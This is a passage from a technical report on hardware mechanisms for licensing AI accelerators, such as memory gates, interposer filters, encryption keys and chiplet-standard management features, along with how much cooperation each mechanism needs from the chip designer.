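| Samsung's HBM4E samples | 14 Gb/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| SK hynix's HBM4E samples | up to 16 Gb/s | about 4 TB/s |

The MI455X figures are the package's total divided by its twelve stacks. Samsung's HBM4E figures come from Semicon Leaders Asia's *Samsung Ships Industry’s First 12-Layer HBM4E Samples to Strengthen AI Memory Leadership*, which puts them more than 20 percent above the company's HBM4. The HBM4 row is calculated from that percentage. The speed of SK hynix's samples comes from DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Ships Samples of 12-Layer Next-Gen 'HBM4E'*, and their bandwidth comes from Mujtaba (2026), *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*.

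### What still runs without HBM

A compute die has little memory of its own. The H100's main cache holds 50 megabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes of HBM. A job that needs new data from HBM at 3 terabytes per second would go through 50 megabytes in about 17 microseconds, so it would stall roughly that soon after the gate closed.

Running a language model requires a constant supply of new data. Petrie and Aarne give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word). At one byte per parameter, serving a single user means reading 37 gigabytes per token. Holding the whole model in caches the size of the H100's would take more than 13,000 accelerators.

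The compute die could instead fetch data from outside the package. The H100's PCIe bandwidth is 128 gigabytes per second counting both directions, so the die can receive only 64. Reading 37 gigabytes takes 12 milliseconds from HBM and 580 milliseconds over PCIe, which is 47 times as long.

Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training, would slow down less because they use each number many times. Suppose the compute die keeps an n by n block of results in its cache and, at each step, reads one column and one row of inputs, each containing n one-byte numbers. Each step then reads 2n bytes and performs 2n² operations, or n operations per byte. A 50-megabyte cache can hold a block of four-byte results with n at about 3,500. At 64 gigabytes per second, the compute die could then do about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 11 percent of the H100's maximum.

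NVLink, NVIDIA's link between accelerators, can deliver 450 gigabytes per second, for which the same calculation gives about 80 percent. Real software would fall well short of both figures because it would use the cache less efficiently than the calculation assumes, and training has to store many intermediate results. Even so, a gate on HBM alone could leave a lot of arithmetic running if the owner attached other memory to those links. Some accelerators will also have a second kind of memory, which the gate would have to cover too. AMD's MI450 generation, for example, supports LPDDR, a slower type with more capacity, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

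For now, NVIDIA's firmware closes most of this gap. The start-up program copies the main management firmware into the accelerator's own memory, so an accelerator without HBM would not finish starting. To run the accelerator from host memory alone, an owner would need different firmware signed by NVIDIA.

### A security die that relays all the traffic

The security die would have the most control as a relay, with the compute die connected to the HBM only through it. The security die could then block all access, check each address, count the bytes or encrypt the data.

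The cost in power is

P = 8 × B × E

where B is the traffic in bytes per second and E is the energy needed to send one bit between dies. The table assumes 0.5 picojoules per bit, a round figure for a short link inside a package rather than a measurement of HBM. The results change in proportion to it.

| Traffic | One crossing | Two crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 TB/s (an H100, or one fast HBM4 stack) | 12 W | 24 W |
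| 20 TB/s | 80 W | 160 W |
| 23.3 TB/s (an MI455X) | 93 W | 186 W |
| 49 TB/s (twelve HBM4E stacks at 16 Gb/s) | 197 W | 393 W |

Data has to cross once even without a relay, so a relay adds the power needed for one more crossing, 93 watts. That is nearly 5 percent of the power in a package drawing 2,000 watts. If sending and receiving use equal energy, all 93 watts would heat the relay itself, because it does both. Checking or encrypting the data would add more heat.

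The relay would also be large. If each of Rubin's two compute dies measures 800 square millimetres, the 16 percent that Ahmad and colleagues estimate comes to 256 square millimetres in total. A relay would need a similar set of PHYs facing the memory and a second set facing the compute dies. It could leave out some of the controller logic, but it would still be much larger than a die that auditors could inspect easily.

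The contacts take less room. A relay for one memory stack needs 2,048 data contacts on each side. At a spacing of 36 micrometres, which Intel has validated in a test package, the 4,096 contacts fill about 5.3 square millimetres, not counting those for commands, power and ground. But twelve stacks around a package cannot all be next to one small die, so the integrator would probably need a relay beside each stack, with one security die controlling them all.

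Checking requests adds delay. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) gives the most relevant published figures, from simulations of circuits that check messages inside an active interposer. A check takes two clock cycles for a message from a processor chiplet and three for one from a memory controller. At the interposer's 250 megahertz, the two checks together add 20 nanoseconds per round trip. The relay's own links would add more delay.

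Accelerators can tolerate some delay by keeping more requests in progress. The extra data in progress equals bandwidth multiplied by delay, so a delay of 20 nanoseconds at 23.3 terabytes per second adds 466 kilobytes, which is small next to tens of megabytes of cache. The fixed timing between controller and memory is a more serious problem, as it was for Google's Titan on the SPI link. If data arrives 20 nanoseconds late, the read fails, unless the controller's designer allowed for a timing setting that long.

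A simpler version would relay only the commands and leave the data wires connected directly between the compute die and its memory, so the security die would have far fewer wires to handle. It could still check addresses, and it could cut off access by withholding commands, since memory that receives no commands returns no data. But it could not encrypt or inspect the data, and the memory controller would still have to allow for the delayed commands, including when it sends data to be written.

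### Security logic in the HBM base die

All of a memory stack's traffic already passes through its base die, so security logic there adds no crossing between dies. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposal puts an open-source chiplet in this position to observe the computation. A gate could be much simpler, because it would only have to ignore reads and writes until it received a valid permission, and keep refreshing the memory so that no data was lost.

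With a standard HBM interface, such a gate can only answer a command on time or not at all. It cannot slow the compute die by delaying replies, because each reply must arrive at the controller on the other side at a fixed moment. A missing reply would look like a memory fault and probably crash the job, so the security die would have to warn the compute die's firmware first, as it would before cutting power.

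Custom HBM removes this restriction. It keeps the ordinary memory layers but replaces the base die with one designed for a particular customer and made on an advanced logic process. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Marvell's custom base die can contain the memory controller, management and monitoring functions, custom logic and connections to additional memory. If the controller is in the base die, the compute die sends a request and waits however long the controller takes to reply, so the base die could delay some requests and refuse others.

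The security die could then use memory access to slow the compute die as well as stop it. It could allow full-speed access for only part of each millisecond, or open only some of the stacks. With one stack open, an MI455X would have 36 of its 432 gigabytes and a twelfth of its bandwidth. Generating text for a few users would slow roughly in proportion to bandwidth, while large matrix multiplications would slow less.

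Marvell has commercial reasons for moving the controller. It claims that custom HBM reduces the area that memory circuits occupy on the processor by about 60 percent. In its example, 1,024 data wires running at 32 gigabits per second carry the same 4.1 terabytes per second as HBM4E's 2,048 wires at 16. The connection across the interposer shrinks from 6.5 to 1.5 millimetres. These figures come from Marvell's own analysis, presented at a 2026 packaging conference, not from a finished accelerator.

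Other companies have similar plans. Ahmad and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Feynman, a generation after Rubin, will use custom HBM. Rißka's *HBM der Zukunft* covers the plans Samsung presented in August 2026 for custom HBM with new base dies. Schilling's *HBM4E und HBM5* reports that TSMC has detailed how it will make base dies for those two generations. Security logic in the base die is therefore technically possible in accelerators now in development, although none of these companies has announced a permission check.

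Heat limits how much logic the base die can hold, because the memory sits directly on top of it and needs more frequent refreshing when hot. Samsung modelled stacks whose base dies used up to three times the normal power. As the base die's power rose, heat from the neighbouring processor fell from 13 to 5 percent of the stack's total thermal resistance, so the stack's own heat became the larger problem. A new way of bonding the layers cut total thermal resistance by 7.7 percent with liquid cooling. A gate that occasionally checks a signature would add almost no heat, but an encryption engine running at full memory speed would add more.

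Auditing is a greater difficulty, because a custom base die would mix the security logic with the trade secrets of the memory maker and the processor designer. Auditors would have to confirm that no test mode or alternative connection bypasses the gate. A package with twelve stacks would also need twelve working gates, because one ungated stack would leave the compute die with usable memory.

To swap the memory stack in a finished package, someone would have to remove the whole stack and attach another, which would probably destroy something. The swap is easier before assembly. An ordinary stack without the gate would fit in the same place if the package used the standard interface, but not if it used one like Marvell's.

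### Filters in an active interposer

The most detailed research on controlling memory access inside a package puts the controls underneath the dies. In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019), Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues proposed an active interposer that checks every memory request from untrusted chiplets. They developed the idea further in *2.5D Root of Trust: Secure System-Level Integration of Untrusted Chiplets* (2020). Several of them also co-wrote the 2026 review by Williams and colleagues, whose title begins the same way.

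The test design has 64 ARM Cortex-M0 processors, very small cores intended for simple devices, divided among four chiplets. Four more chiplets hold 1 megabyte of memory each. The interposer contains the bus that connects all the chiplets, and a transaction monitor guards each memory chiplet.

A monitor applies two kinds of rule. An address rule specifies a processor, a range of addresses and permission to read, write or both. The monitor blocks any request that no address rule allows, an approach called deny by default. A data rule prohibits a processor from writing a particular value to a range of addresses, for example to stop it from copying a secret key into shared memory.

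The interposer attaches the processor's identity to each request, so one chiplet cannot send requests under another's identity. Every refusal takes the same time and returns the same error, so a refusal does not reveal whether the address was protected or unused.

In one simulated test, the processors shared the work of a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. The monitor let processor 2 use two ranges of addresses but not the single address between them, where processor 1 stored its result. When processor 2 tried to overwrite that result, the monitor blocked the write. Checking the address took no extra clock cycles, while checking a data rule took one.

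The researchers also laid out the circuits in detail to estimate their overhead. Park, Kim and colleagues did the same for a 64-core processor based on the open RISC-V instruction set in *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs* (2020). Williams and colleagues summarise the results.

| Comparison | Power | Longest circuit delay | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabeel and colleagues: security added, 65 nm interposer | +14.1% | +20.2% | Die area unchanged |
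| Nabeel and colleagues: the same, but with a 90 nm interposer | +29.7% | +63.5% | Die area unchanged |
| The 2020 paper: security added, 90 nm interposer | +12.95% | +1.13% | Logic area +9.18%, die area unchanged |
| Park and colleagues: secure active interposer replaces an unsecured passive one | −3.2% | Not given | Total silicon −18.5% |

The 2019 percentages for the 90-nanometre interposer use the same unsecured baseline as the row above, so they include the effect of an older manufacturing process. The 2020 paper compares two versions that both have an active interposer and differ only in their security circuits. Total wiring grew by 32.79 percent, and the number of logic elements in the interposer rose from about 70,000 to 249,000. Each monitor held 16 rules of each kind, and doubling the number of rules roughly doubled most of the overheads.

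The savings in Park and colleagues' design come from moving the network and voltage regulators out of separate chiplets and into the interposer, not from the security features. Placing the regulators nearer the load cut the largest voltage drop by 73.7 percent. The circuits filled only 2.68 percent of the interposer, so most of it was still plain wiring and manufacturing defects would ruin few interposers. This suggests that the savings from an active interposer can offset the overhead of its security features if the integrator wants one for other reasons.

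### Checking the messages between caches

Address rules don't stop an attack that leaks data through coherence messages, which processors exchange to keep their cached copies of the same data consistent. In the protocol that Chacon and colleagues studied, a write can cause a broadcast that makes every chiplet discard its copy. They simulated a program that sent secrets by writing to chosen addresses, while a malicious circuit in another chiplet read the resulting broadcasts. The program sent 4.22 megabits per second without breaking any address rule.

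Their solution adds coherence message checkers to the interposer. The checker at each chiplet's connection looks up every message's address in a table to confirm that the chiplet may use that part of memory. A checker at each memory controller keeps broadcasts from reaching chiplets that have no access to the data. The table divides memory into 64 regions and stores two bits per chiplet for each region, so the tables for the whole system take 1.5 kilobytes. If a chiplet sends a forbidden message, the checker raises an error and the entire system stops.

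Chacon and colleagues simulated 64 processors on eight chiplets. The checkers raised the average time for a message to cross the network by 39 percent, but they slowed programs running alone by only about 4 percent on average, because most programs found most of their data in their caches and rarely had to wait. One speech-recognition program missed its second-level cache 68 percent of the time and ran about 27 percent slower. With larger queues in the network, the average slowdown fell to about 2 percent. When two programs ran at once, results ranged from 5 percent slower to 6 percent faster. The speedups occurred because withholding broadcasts freed up the network.

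### From a 64-core processor to an accelerator

The 4 percent figure is of little use for judging an AI accelerator, because the simulated interposer links are much slower than HBM. They are 64 or 128 bits wide and run at 250 megahertz, so they carry 2 or 4 gigabytes per second. One HBM4E stack carries about a thousand times as much as the faster link. The 2020 design is slower still, since its longest circuit delay limits the clock to about 100 megahertz. At that speed, a monitor on its 32-bit bus could pass at most 0.4 gigabytes per second.

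AI work also fetches a lot of data from outside the cache, as the speech-recognition program did, which suggests a loss above the average. On the other hand, the simulated processors were simple and waited for each memory access, while an accelerator works on many requests at once, which could reduce the loss. The simulation does not show which effect would be larger.

Checkers that inspect only addresses could probably keep up with the memory traffic. If each access moves 64 bytes, one of the MI455X's stacks handles about 30 billion accesses per second. A checker that handles one access per cycle at 250 megahertz would need about 120 copies per stack, or about 1,460 for the whole package. If each copy held a 128-byte table, the tables would total under 200 kilobytes. Moving the data itself through a network in the interposer, at terabytes per second, would be much harder, so the data would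 have to stay on its direct wires while the checkers controlled only the requests.

In packages like the MI455X, small silicon bridges carry the dense wiring between neighbouring dies, so they are already in a suitable place. The 2020 paper suggests restricting the interposer's transistors to a bridge of this kind. Intel's roadmap includes bridges with active circuits, and Ahmad and colleagues think TSMC is further ahead with them. A bridge made in a trusted factory, with a permission check between the compute die and its HBM, would in effect be a security die under the others.

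A larger difference between this research and a licensing scheme is who the attacker is. The 2020 paper assumes that chiplets and software may be malicious but that the owner is honest, and it excludes physical attacks by the user. The owner's trusted equipment loads the rules. In a licensing scheme, the owner is the person most likely to attack the interposer, so an outside authority would have to sign the rules, and the interposer would need protection against tampering.

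### Can a separate die observe enough?

Williams and colleagues object that a root of trust in its own chiplet can observe only the traffic that reaches it. This objection matters more for memory than for power, because a malicious chiplet could reach the memory by another route. The 2020 paper adds that a security chiplet on a passive interposer would become a bottleneck, and that the integrator would then need trusted manufacturing for both the interposer and the chiplet.

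The best reply is in a footnote to the 2019 paper, where Nabeel and colleagues accept that the security features could go in a separate chiplet from a trusted factory if the interposer's wiring routes all traffic through that chiplet. They warn that this might limit bandwidth, and the figures for a relay show how serious that limit would be for an accelerator.

The reply also depends on the interposer being wired as designed. A passive interposer contains no logic, but an extra set of wires between the compute die and memory would defeat the relay. Auditors would have to compare the finished wiring with its design. This is simpler than checking billions of transistors, and it doesn't require them to check how the compute die was manufactured.

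### Controlling memory without carrying its traffic

A security die that only controls whether the memory can start needs very few wires. HBM stacks have a reset input, and while the security die holds it active, the memory does not respond to the controller. The security die could also withhold one of the stack's smaller power supplies. Either method works with standard HBM and adds almost no power use or delay.

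However, the reset level and the supply voltage are standard inputs, so an attacker who reaches the wires can replace them. The integrator would also need to control every stack, and resetting the memory during a job would interrupt its refreshes and lose the data. In a package like the MI455X, the security die could instead command the memory controllers on the fabric and cache dies to stop serving the compute dies while still refreshing the HBM. AMD would have to design those controllers to act on the command.

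The other approach is to encrypt everything in HBM and have the security die supply the key. An engine in the memory controller would encrypt data going to HBM and decrypt data coming back. The security die would send the key, a few dozen bytes, at start-up and handle none of the memory traffic.

This works well for protecting data. DRAM can hold its contents for a while after losing power, especially when cold, so cutting the power does not immediately make model weights unreadable. Erasing the 32-byte encryption key does, no matter how many gigabytes the memory holds. The security die could therefore respond to a break-in by erasing the key as well as cutting the power.

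Without the security die's key, the compute die can still write new data and read it back if it can choose its own key or if its firmware can switch encryption off. The owner would lose whatever was in memory under the old key but could load another copy of the model and continue. To prevent this, the encryption engine must block all data until it receives a key from the genuine security die. The engine could be on the compute die or in a custom base die, but its designer has to build in this block.

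An attacker could record this key and reuse it, as with a firmware key, so the engine and the security die have to authenticate each other and agree on a new key each time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the programs running on the accelerator could do the encryption without special hardware, but note that getting the keys to those programs safely is still unsolved.

### What encryption would cost

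Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost for an H100 in 2025. They considered AES-GCM, a common method that both encrypts data and produces a tag for detecting changes. They count about 50 operations per byte for encryption and half as many again for the tag, or 75 in total. The share of the accelerator's computing power is then

75 × B / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

where B is the traffic in bytes per second and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ is the number of simple operations an H100 can do per second.

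| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3,000 billion | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 billion | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 billion | about 0.5% |

The printed formula for PCIe uses 3,000 billion, the figure for HBM, which would give 11 percent. The reported 0.5 percent matches 128 billion, so the mistake seems to be in the printed number, not the result.

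Petrie and Aarne offer these as order-of-magnitude estimates. If the same share applied to the H100's 700 watts, encrypting HBM traffic would use about 80 watts, or 3.3 picojoules per bit, which is more than six times the energy assumed earlier for crossing between dies. At the MI455X's bandwidth, encryption would use over 600 watts. Only dedicated encryption circuits would make sense at that speed, and Petrie and Aarne expect such circuits to do better than their estimate.

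The added delay can be small because AES-GCM combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits that the engine can calculate from the key and a counter before the data arrives. But the engine must never use the same counter value twice with the same key, because an attacker could then work out secret information.

Meeting that rule is harder for memory than for a network link, because programs rewrite the same address many times. The engine has to track a fresh counter for each write and also store the tags. A 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data would add 25 percent to memory and bandwidth use. Larger blocks would reduce this, but then a small change would require reading and rewriting a whole block. A designer could save bandwidth by leaving out the tags and counters. The data would still be hidden, but the engine couldn't detect whether someone had altered it.

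### How the designs compare

| Design | Main cost | What a bypass requires | Do current custom base dies allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay for all traffic | A second crossing and a large die | Reconnecting 2,048 data wires per stack | There is little reason to add one, since the base die already carries the traffic |
| Logic in the base die | Custom design, and some heat under the memory | Replacing the stack | Yes, as custom logic |
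| Filters in an active interposer | Active silicon under the dies | Rewiring beneath the dies | They do not depend on the base die |
| Control of reset or a small supply | A few wires | Supplying a steady voltage | Yes, and so does standard HBM |
| Control of the encryption key | An encryption engine | Obtaining the key or disabling the engine | Yes, if the customer adds an engine |

Logic in a custom base die seems the strongest of these options for an accelerator several years away. It covers all the traffic without a second crossing, and it can limit the compute die as well as stop it. A small security die could hold the keys and make the decisions, and simple gates in the base dies could carry them out. For a package with standard HBM, control of the reset line is the only cheap option, and it adds little protection beyond a power gate.

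### Why addresses do not reveal the purpose of the work

Address rules can deny a compute die some or all of its memory, but they cannot be used to distinguish permitted AI work from forbidden work. An address gives only the location of a number in memory, not whether the number belongs to a medical model or a weapons model, or whether the owner has a licence to train that model. Software chooses the locations, so an owner can arrange the same computation in memory in many ways.

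Data rules do not help much either. A monitor can look for a particular secret key because the key's exact value is known, but nobody knows a forbidden model's parameters in advance, and they change at every step of training.

Limiting the amount of memory seems more promising, since large models need more of it, but a limit would make forbidden training slower and more expensive without identifying it as forbidden. Developers spread large models over many accelerators, so each one holds only a share of the data. Training often needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters and the figures used to update them. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so it would need about 6.5 terabytes, or about 0.4 gigabytes for each of the 16,000 H100s in Meta's run if divided evenly. Intermediate results take up much more memory, but software can recalculate many of them instead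 of storing them.

Memory access patterns give some indication of what work the compute die is doing. Training writes large amounts of updated data, for example, while answering users' questions mostly involves reading parameters that stay the same. Petrie and Aarne discuss classifying work from signs like these, including memory use, power and communication between accelerators, and expect both false alarms and missed violations. An owner who doesn't mind getting caught could also keep changing a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it.

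One proposal for stronger checks has the developer declare each operation and a guarantee processor repeat a random sample of them. These checks need access to the data, which conflicts with encrypting it on the compute die. If the data leaves that die encrypted, a relay or base die without the key can observe only addresses, timing and the amount of traffic.

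## Which control points need the compute die's designer to cooperate?

Some of the gates described so far work on any compute die, while others need a circuit that only the compute die's designer can add. For example, an integrator can put an HBM stack's reset wire under the security die's control without the designer's help, but the integrator cannot make a finished compute die check a signature. The gates that need the least help from the designer also tend to be the easiest for an owner to bypass.

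### Four levels of cooperation

1. No help. The package integrator acts alone, using published standards and the wiring it controls.
2. Disclosure. The designer leaves the die as it is but explains how it connects. The integrator gets a map of the contacts, the order in which the supplies have to rise, and a list of every clock that can reach the logic.
3. Passive change. The designer alters the die so that it depends on the control point, for example by leaving out a backup oscillator or adding a plain input wire. The die still cannot distinguish the security die from a substitute.
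4. Enforcement. The die itself checks a key, a signature or a heartbeat (a signed message that has to keep arriving) and stops if the check fails.

A firmware change counts as a change to the die here, because an accelerator like the H100 accepts only firmware signed by its maker. The table gives the lowest level at which each design works.

| Control point | Design | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
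| Power | Switch on the input to all the regulators | No help | The regulators already start the supplies in order, and the package has to survive a power failure anyway |
| Power | Licence for a fixed amount of energy | No help | The readings come from the regulators |
| Power | Security die as the regulator | Disclosure | It has to match the die's contacts and its sudden changes in current |
| Power | Commands to separate regulators | Disclosure | The security die needs a safe shutdown order |
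| Power | Control of the PLL's supply | Disclosure | The integrator has to know which contacts feed the PLL and what else can clock the logic |
| Power | Lower voltage as a speed limit | Passive change | The die's firmware has to slow the clock first |
| Clock | Withholding the reference at start-up | Disclosure | The security die has to control every clock that can reach the logic |
| Clock | Removing the reference from a running die | Passive change | The PLL may keep running, so the die needs a circuit that detects the loss |
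| Clock | Slower reference as a speed limit | Passive change | Hardware has to cap the PLL's multiplier |
| Clock | Full-speed clock from the security die | Passive change | The die must have no other fast clock |
| Clock | Wire to the die's main clock gate | Passive change | The die's own firmware must not be able to reopen the gate |
| Clock | Security blocks spread across the die | Enforcement | Each block checks for permission |
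| Boot | Control of reset | Disclosure | The integrator has to know which reset returns the die to its boot ROM |
| Boot | Guarding the flash memory | Disclosure | The security die has to follow the firmware link's protocol |
| Boot | Checking the die's signed firmware reports | Passive change | The die needs a circuit that signs them |
| Boot | Approving firmware that the host supplies | Enforcement | The die's security processor has to wait for approval |
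| Boot | Key or signature at start-up | Enforcement | The die has to refuse to start without it |
| Boot | Repeated permission during a run | Enforcement | The die has to stop itself when the heartbeat stops |
| Memory | Control of the HBM's reset or a small supply | No help | These inputs are on the memory stack |
| Memory | Gate in a base die with the standard interface | No help | The compute die still connects to ordinary HBM |
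| Memory | Filters in an active interposer | Disclosure | The interposer has to handle the dies' protocol |
| Memory | Relay for commands or for all traffic | Passive change | The memory controller has to accept later replies |
| Memory | Custom base die with the memory controller inside | Passive change | The compute die needs a different memory interface |
| Memory | Commands to memory controllers on neighbouring dies | Passive change | In the MI455X, AMD would have to alter the fabric and cache dies |
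| Memory | Encryption with the security die's key | Enforcement | The encryption engine has to block all data without the key |

For some entries, the answer depends on the product. The H100 already signs reports on its firmware, so a security die beside it could check those reports with no cooperation from the designer beyond disclosure. Similarly, the power-reduction pins on the Open Compute Project's accelerator module could be used to limit the accelerator's speed if its maker documented what they do.

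A gate requires the designer to disclose more than an integrator normally needs. The designer already has to share the contact map and the start-up order, because no integrator can build a working package without them. Whoever designs the gate also needs to know what else could start or clock the die, including test clocks, debugging connections and recovery modes, and designers have little ordinary reason to list them all. Some of these routes run through other dies. The processor design company Arm (2025) notes in the beta version of its Chiplet System Architecture that a test port on one chiplet may reach the debugging circuits of others through shared memory addresses.

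### Who else has to agree

Every design needs the cooperation of the packaging house, which places and connects the extra die. If the compute die accepts only one particular security die, the packaging house would probably also write the keys that pair them. ICCC's *Secure Packaging of Chiplets* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a security certification conference, argues that evaluators now have to include packaging houses in their assessments.

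Which other companies must cooperate depends on the control point. A gate in the base die requires the memory maker's cooperation. Filters under the dies require a foundry that can put transistors in an interposer or a bridge, and voltage regulators that check signed commands require a regulator maker willing to add the circuit. The board builder has to provide the security die's standby supply and must not leave a second route to the firmware or the power. Google deliberately left such a route on boards that could run without Titan.

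Each partner also adds a point where the supply chain can be attacked. Arm's threat model includes an adversary who swaps a chiplet for an impostor, or who adds wires or circuits to the interposer during manufacture. The simplest attack on a licensing scheme is to divert compute dies before assembly and have another packaging house package them without a security die. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point when they argue for building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's main chip. The same manufacturing mask then prints both, so nobody can divert one without the other. A separate security die loses that advantage unless the compute die is designed not to run without one.

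### Commodity inputs and secret inputs

Gating a commodity input needs no new circuit on the compute die, which already accepts that input from any source. An integrator can therefore add the gate without the designer's help, but an owner can also bypass it by supplying the input from another source. An attacker cannot replace a secret input without the key, but a secret input can control the compute die only if the die's designer has built in a circuit that requires it.

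Most of the table follows this pattern. Nearly all the designs that need no help or only disclosure use commodity inputs, and all the enforcement designs use secret ones. The designs that need a passive change fall in between. They require new silicon, so they involve most of the delay of enforcement, but an attacker can still bypass them with a plain signal. Their main advantage is that several of them let the security die slow the compute die as well as stop it.

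Three kinds of design don't fit the pattern neatly.

Memory filters in an interposer need no secret and no change to the dies, but they are hard to bypass because an attacker has to rebuild the connection to memory. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, and no one can clip a substitute onto them as they might onto a single clock wire. Even a commodity can be hard to replace if the compute die needs enough of it, as with a supply of 2,000 amperes. This protection is weaker if the attacker will accept slow operation. HBM's fixed timing might mean that the accelerator's memory controller needs changes after all.

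A die other than the compute die can also check the secret. An encryption engine in a custom base die could block data until it received a key from the genuine security die, and a regulator could reject unsigned commands. The compute die would then need no key or checking circuit. But an attacker could replace the gated HBM stack with an ordinary one that has the same interface, or the regulator with one that doesn't check signatures. The compute die is the best place for the check because the attacker wants to use that die and so can't replace it.

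The remaining exception is a compute die that already runs only encrypted firmware and has the decryption key in its fuses. Its designer has built the enforcement circuit for other reasons, such as hiding the firmware from competitors. The security die could then hold the only copy of the encrypted file, and the compute die could not start without it. This would need no new silicon, but the designer would have to stop distributing the file any other way. The file is also a weak secret because it never changes, so a leaked copy would work for as long as the compute die accepted that version.

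A secret input therefore requires a part, usually the compute die, that checks the input and that the owner cannot replace or do without.

### Is "no help" realistic?

NVIDIA and AMD design the compute dies in today's leading accelerators and also integrate the packages, so even a gate that requires no change to the compute die would need their agreement. The dies, interposer and power supply also have to fit one another, so their designers work on them together. To insert a switch into the 12-volt supply, an outsider would need changes to the package's contacts, its substrate and probably the board.

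Google added Titan without the processor makers' help because a server board has standard connections that any company can put a chip on. An accelerator package has few standard connections. The HBM interface is one, which is why two of the four designs that need no help from the compute die's designer are on the memory side.

Sometimes one company designs the compute die and another decides what goes in the package. Marvell designs custom accelerators for other companies, and a cloud company paying for such a design could require a security die. In its architecture, Arm also anticipates a market in which one company designs a chiplet and another buys it for its own package. The buyer might then have a compute die whose designer won't change anything, though the designer would still supply documentation.

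Where one company holds both roles, the levels still indicate how much work that company has to do and how much outsiders have to check. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding changes to all the leading accelerator designs would take roughly one to four years, and warn that the makers' trade secrets could complicate the work. A change to the package alone might take less time because it would not have to wait for a new compute die. A government that could order a company to rewire its package could presumably order it to change its die too, so the practical questions are how long each change would take and whether an inspector could confirm it.

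### A designer who does not help and one who hides a way round

A designer who merely doesn't help may still accidentally leave ways around a gate, such as a PLL that keeps running after losing its reference clock or a recovery mode meant for repairs. The integrator can find many of these by withholding each input in turn from a sample package and checking whether the die keeps working.

Tests are much less useful against a designer who deliberately hides a bypass, since the bypass can stay inactive until it receives a trigger that only the designer knows. The control points differ greatly in how well they work against such a designer.

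Power control depends least on the designer's cooperation. A compute die cannot generate its own energy, and the currents that leak in through signal wires are far too small to run an accelerator. Auditors would still have to confirm that the switch controls every supply contact, but they can do that by examining the package. A memory gate also works fairly well without the designer's cooperation for work that needs HBM, provided that auditors check the wiring between the dies and any links to other memory.

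A clock gate is much weaker, because a hidden ring oscillator of 62 transistors could replace the clock. A boot gate is no better, since the designer could put a second start-up program in the boot ROM.

Enforcement has the same weakness, although it is the best protection against the owner. The designer builds the circuit that checks the signature, and could make it accept an extra value that only the designer knows. An auditor would have little chance of finding that change in an accelerator with 320 billion transistors. So a buyer or government should want enforcement if it trusts the designer but not the owner, and a power gate it can inspect if it distrusts the designer.

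### What chiplet standards require of each die

Standards could reduce the cooperation that a security die needs from the compute die's designer. If they required every compute die to wait for outside firmware or respond to an outside shutdown signal, the integrator would only have to connect the security die to those inputs.

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), the main open standard for links between dies, comes close to this. Das Sharma's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* describes a management network in which one element, the director, finds and configures the other dies and acts as the root of trust. The network can use its own four-contact link, separate from the main data. All of this is optional, including the security functions.

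Version 3.0, released in August 2025, added functions that a security die could use almost directly. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) explains that a director chiplet can fetch firmware from a flash chip and send the other dies the first replaceable firmware they run, so the dies don't each need their own flash chip. Each die waits for this firmware and needs only a simple circuit to receive it. The management link carries 800 megabits per second in each direction, so a megabyte would take about 0.01 seconds, not counting overhead. The link's maximum length rose from 25 to 100 millimetres, so the director can connect directly to every die in a large package. Urgent messages, such as an order to power down, take at most 60 nanoseconds.

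UCIe 3.0 also defines shared wires for two emergencies. One signals all the dies to slow down when any of them overheats, and the other signals the power source to shut off. A security die on these wires could slow or stop the package with a standard signal. However, as with a shared reset line, the compute die keeps running if an attacker cuts the security die's connection. That default is reasonable for heat protection, where nobody is trying to stop the warning, but wrong for a licence.

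The management functions remain optional in UCIe 3.0, according to DQIndia's *UCIe Consortium intros 3.0 spec with 64 GT/s performance and enhanced manageability*. A compute die can therefore comply with UCIe without supporting any of them.

The Open Compute Project's main standard in this area is the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture. The Open Compute Project (2025) announced it as a version of Arm's architecture that works with any type of processor and covers accelerators and memory. The project's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026) lists it among newly approved contributions. Two months earlier, in February, Posner (2026) described it in *Accelerating Chiplet Interoperability* as still maturing and expected Arm's version to become one implementation of it.

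Arm's rules show how close such a standard can come to enforcement. Each chiplet that takes part in the system's security contains a "trusted security agent", an isolated block with its own secrets. One agent in the package, the primary, serves as the root of trust. The others give it control of their security state, which determines, for example, whether debugging connections are open. Under the full set of rules, each chiplet's agent also controls when that chiplet's system controller can start, and the system controller manages the chiplet's resets, clocks and power.

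If the primary agent were on the security die, a chain of command would run from it to the compute die's power and clocks. But the compute die's agent first boots on its own, from its own code, and isn't required to wait for the primary agent's permission before starting the controller. A designer could make the security die's control enforceable by adding that requirement. Arm also recommends encrypting important commands between chiplets and protecting them against replay, both of which a heartbeat would need.

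Arm's threat model covers attackers who probe the wires between chiplets but excludes those who cut into a chiplet. It lists the end user among the people the system protects, but a licensing scheme would have to add the end user to the list of attackers.

The Open Compute Project also published S.O.L.I.D., a list of security requirements for data-centre devices, in January 2026. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes Keysight's evaluation service, summarises the list. An accelerator must reject old firmware, and its root of trust must resist deliberate electrical disturbances and measure the firmware so that outsiders can request a signed report. The list recommends Caliptra as the root of trust. The requirements are guidance for designers, and reviewers can explain why a product that misses one is still secure.

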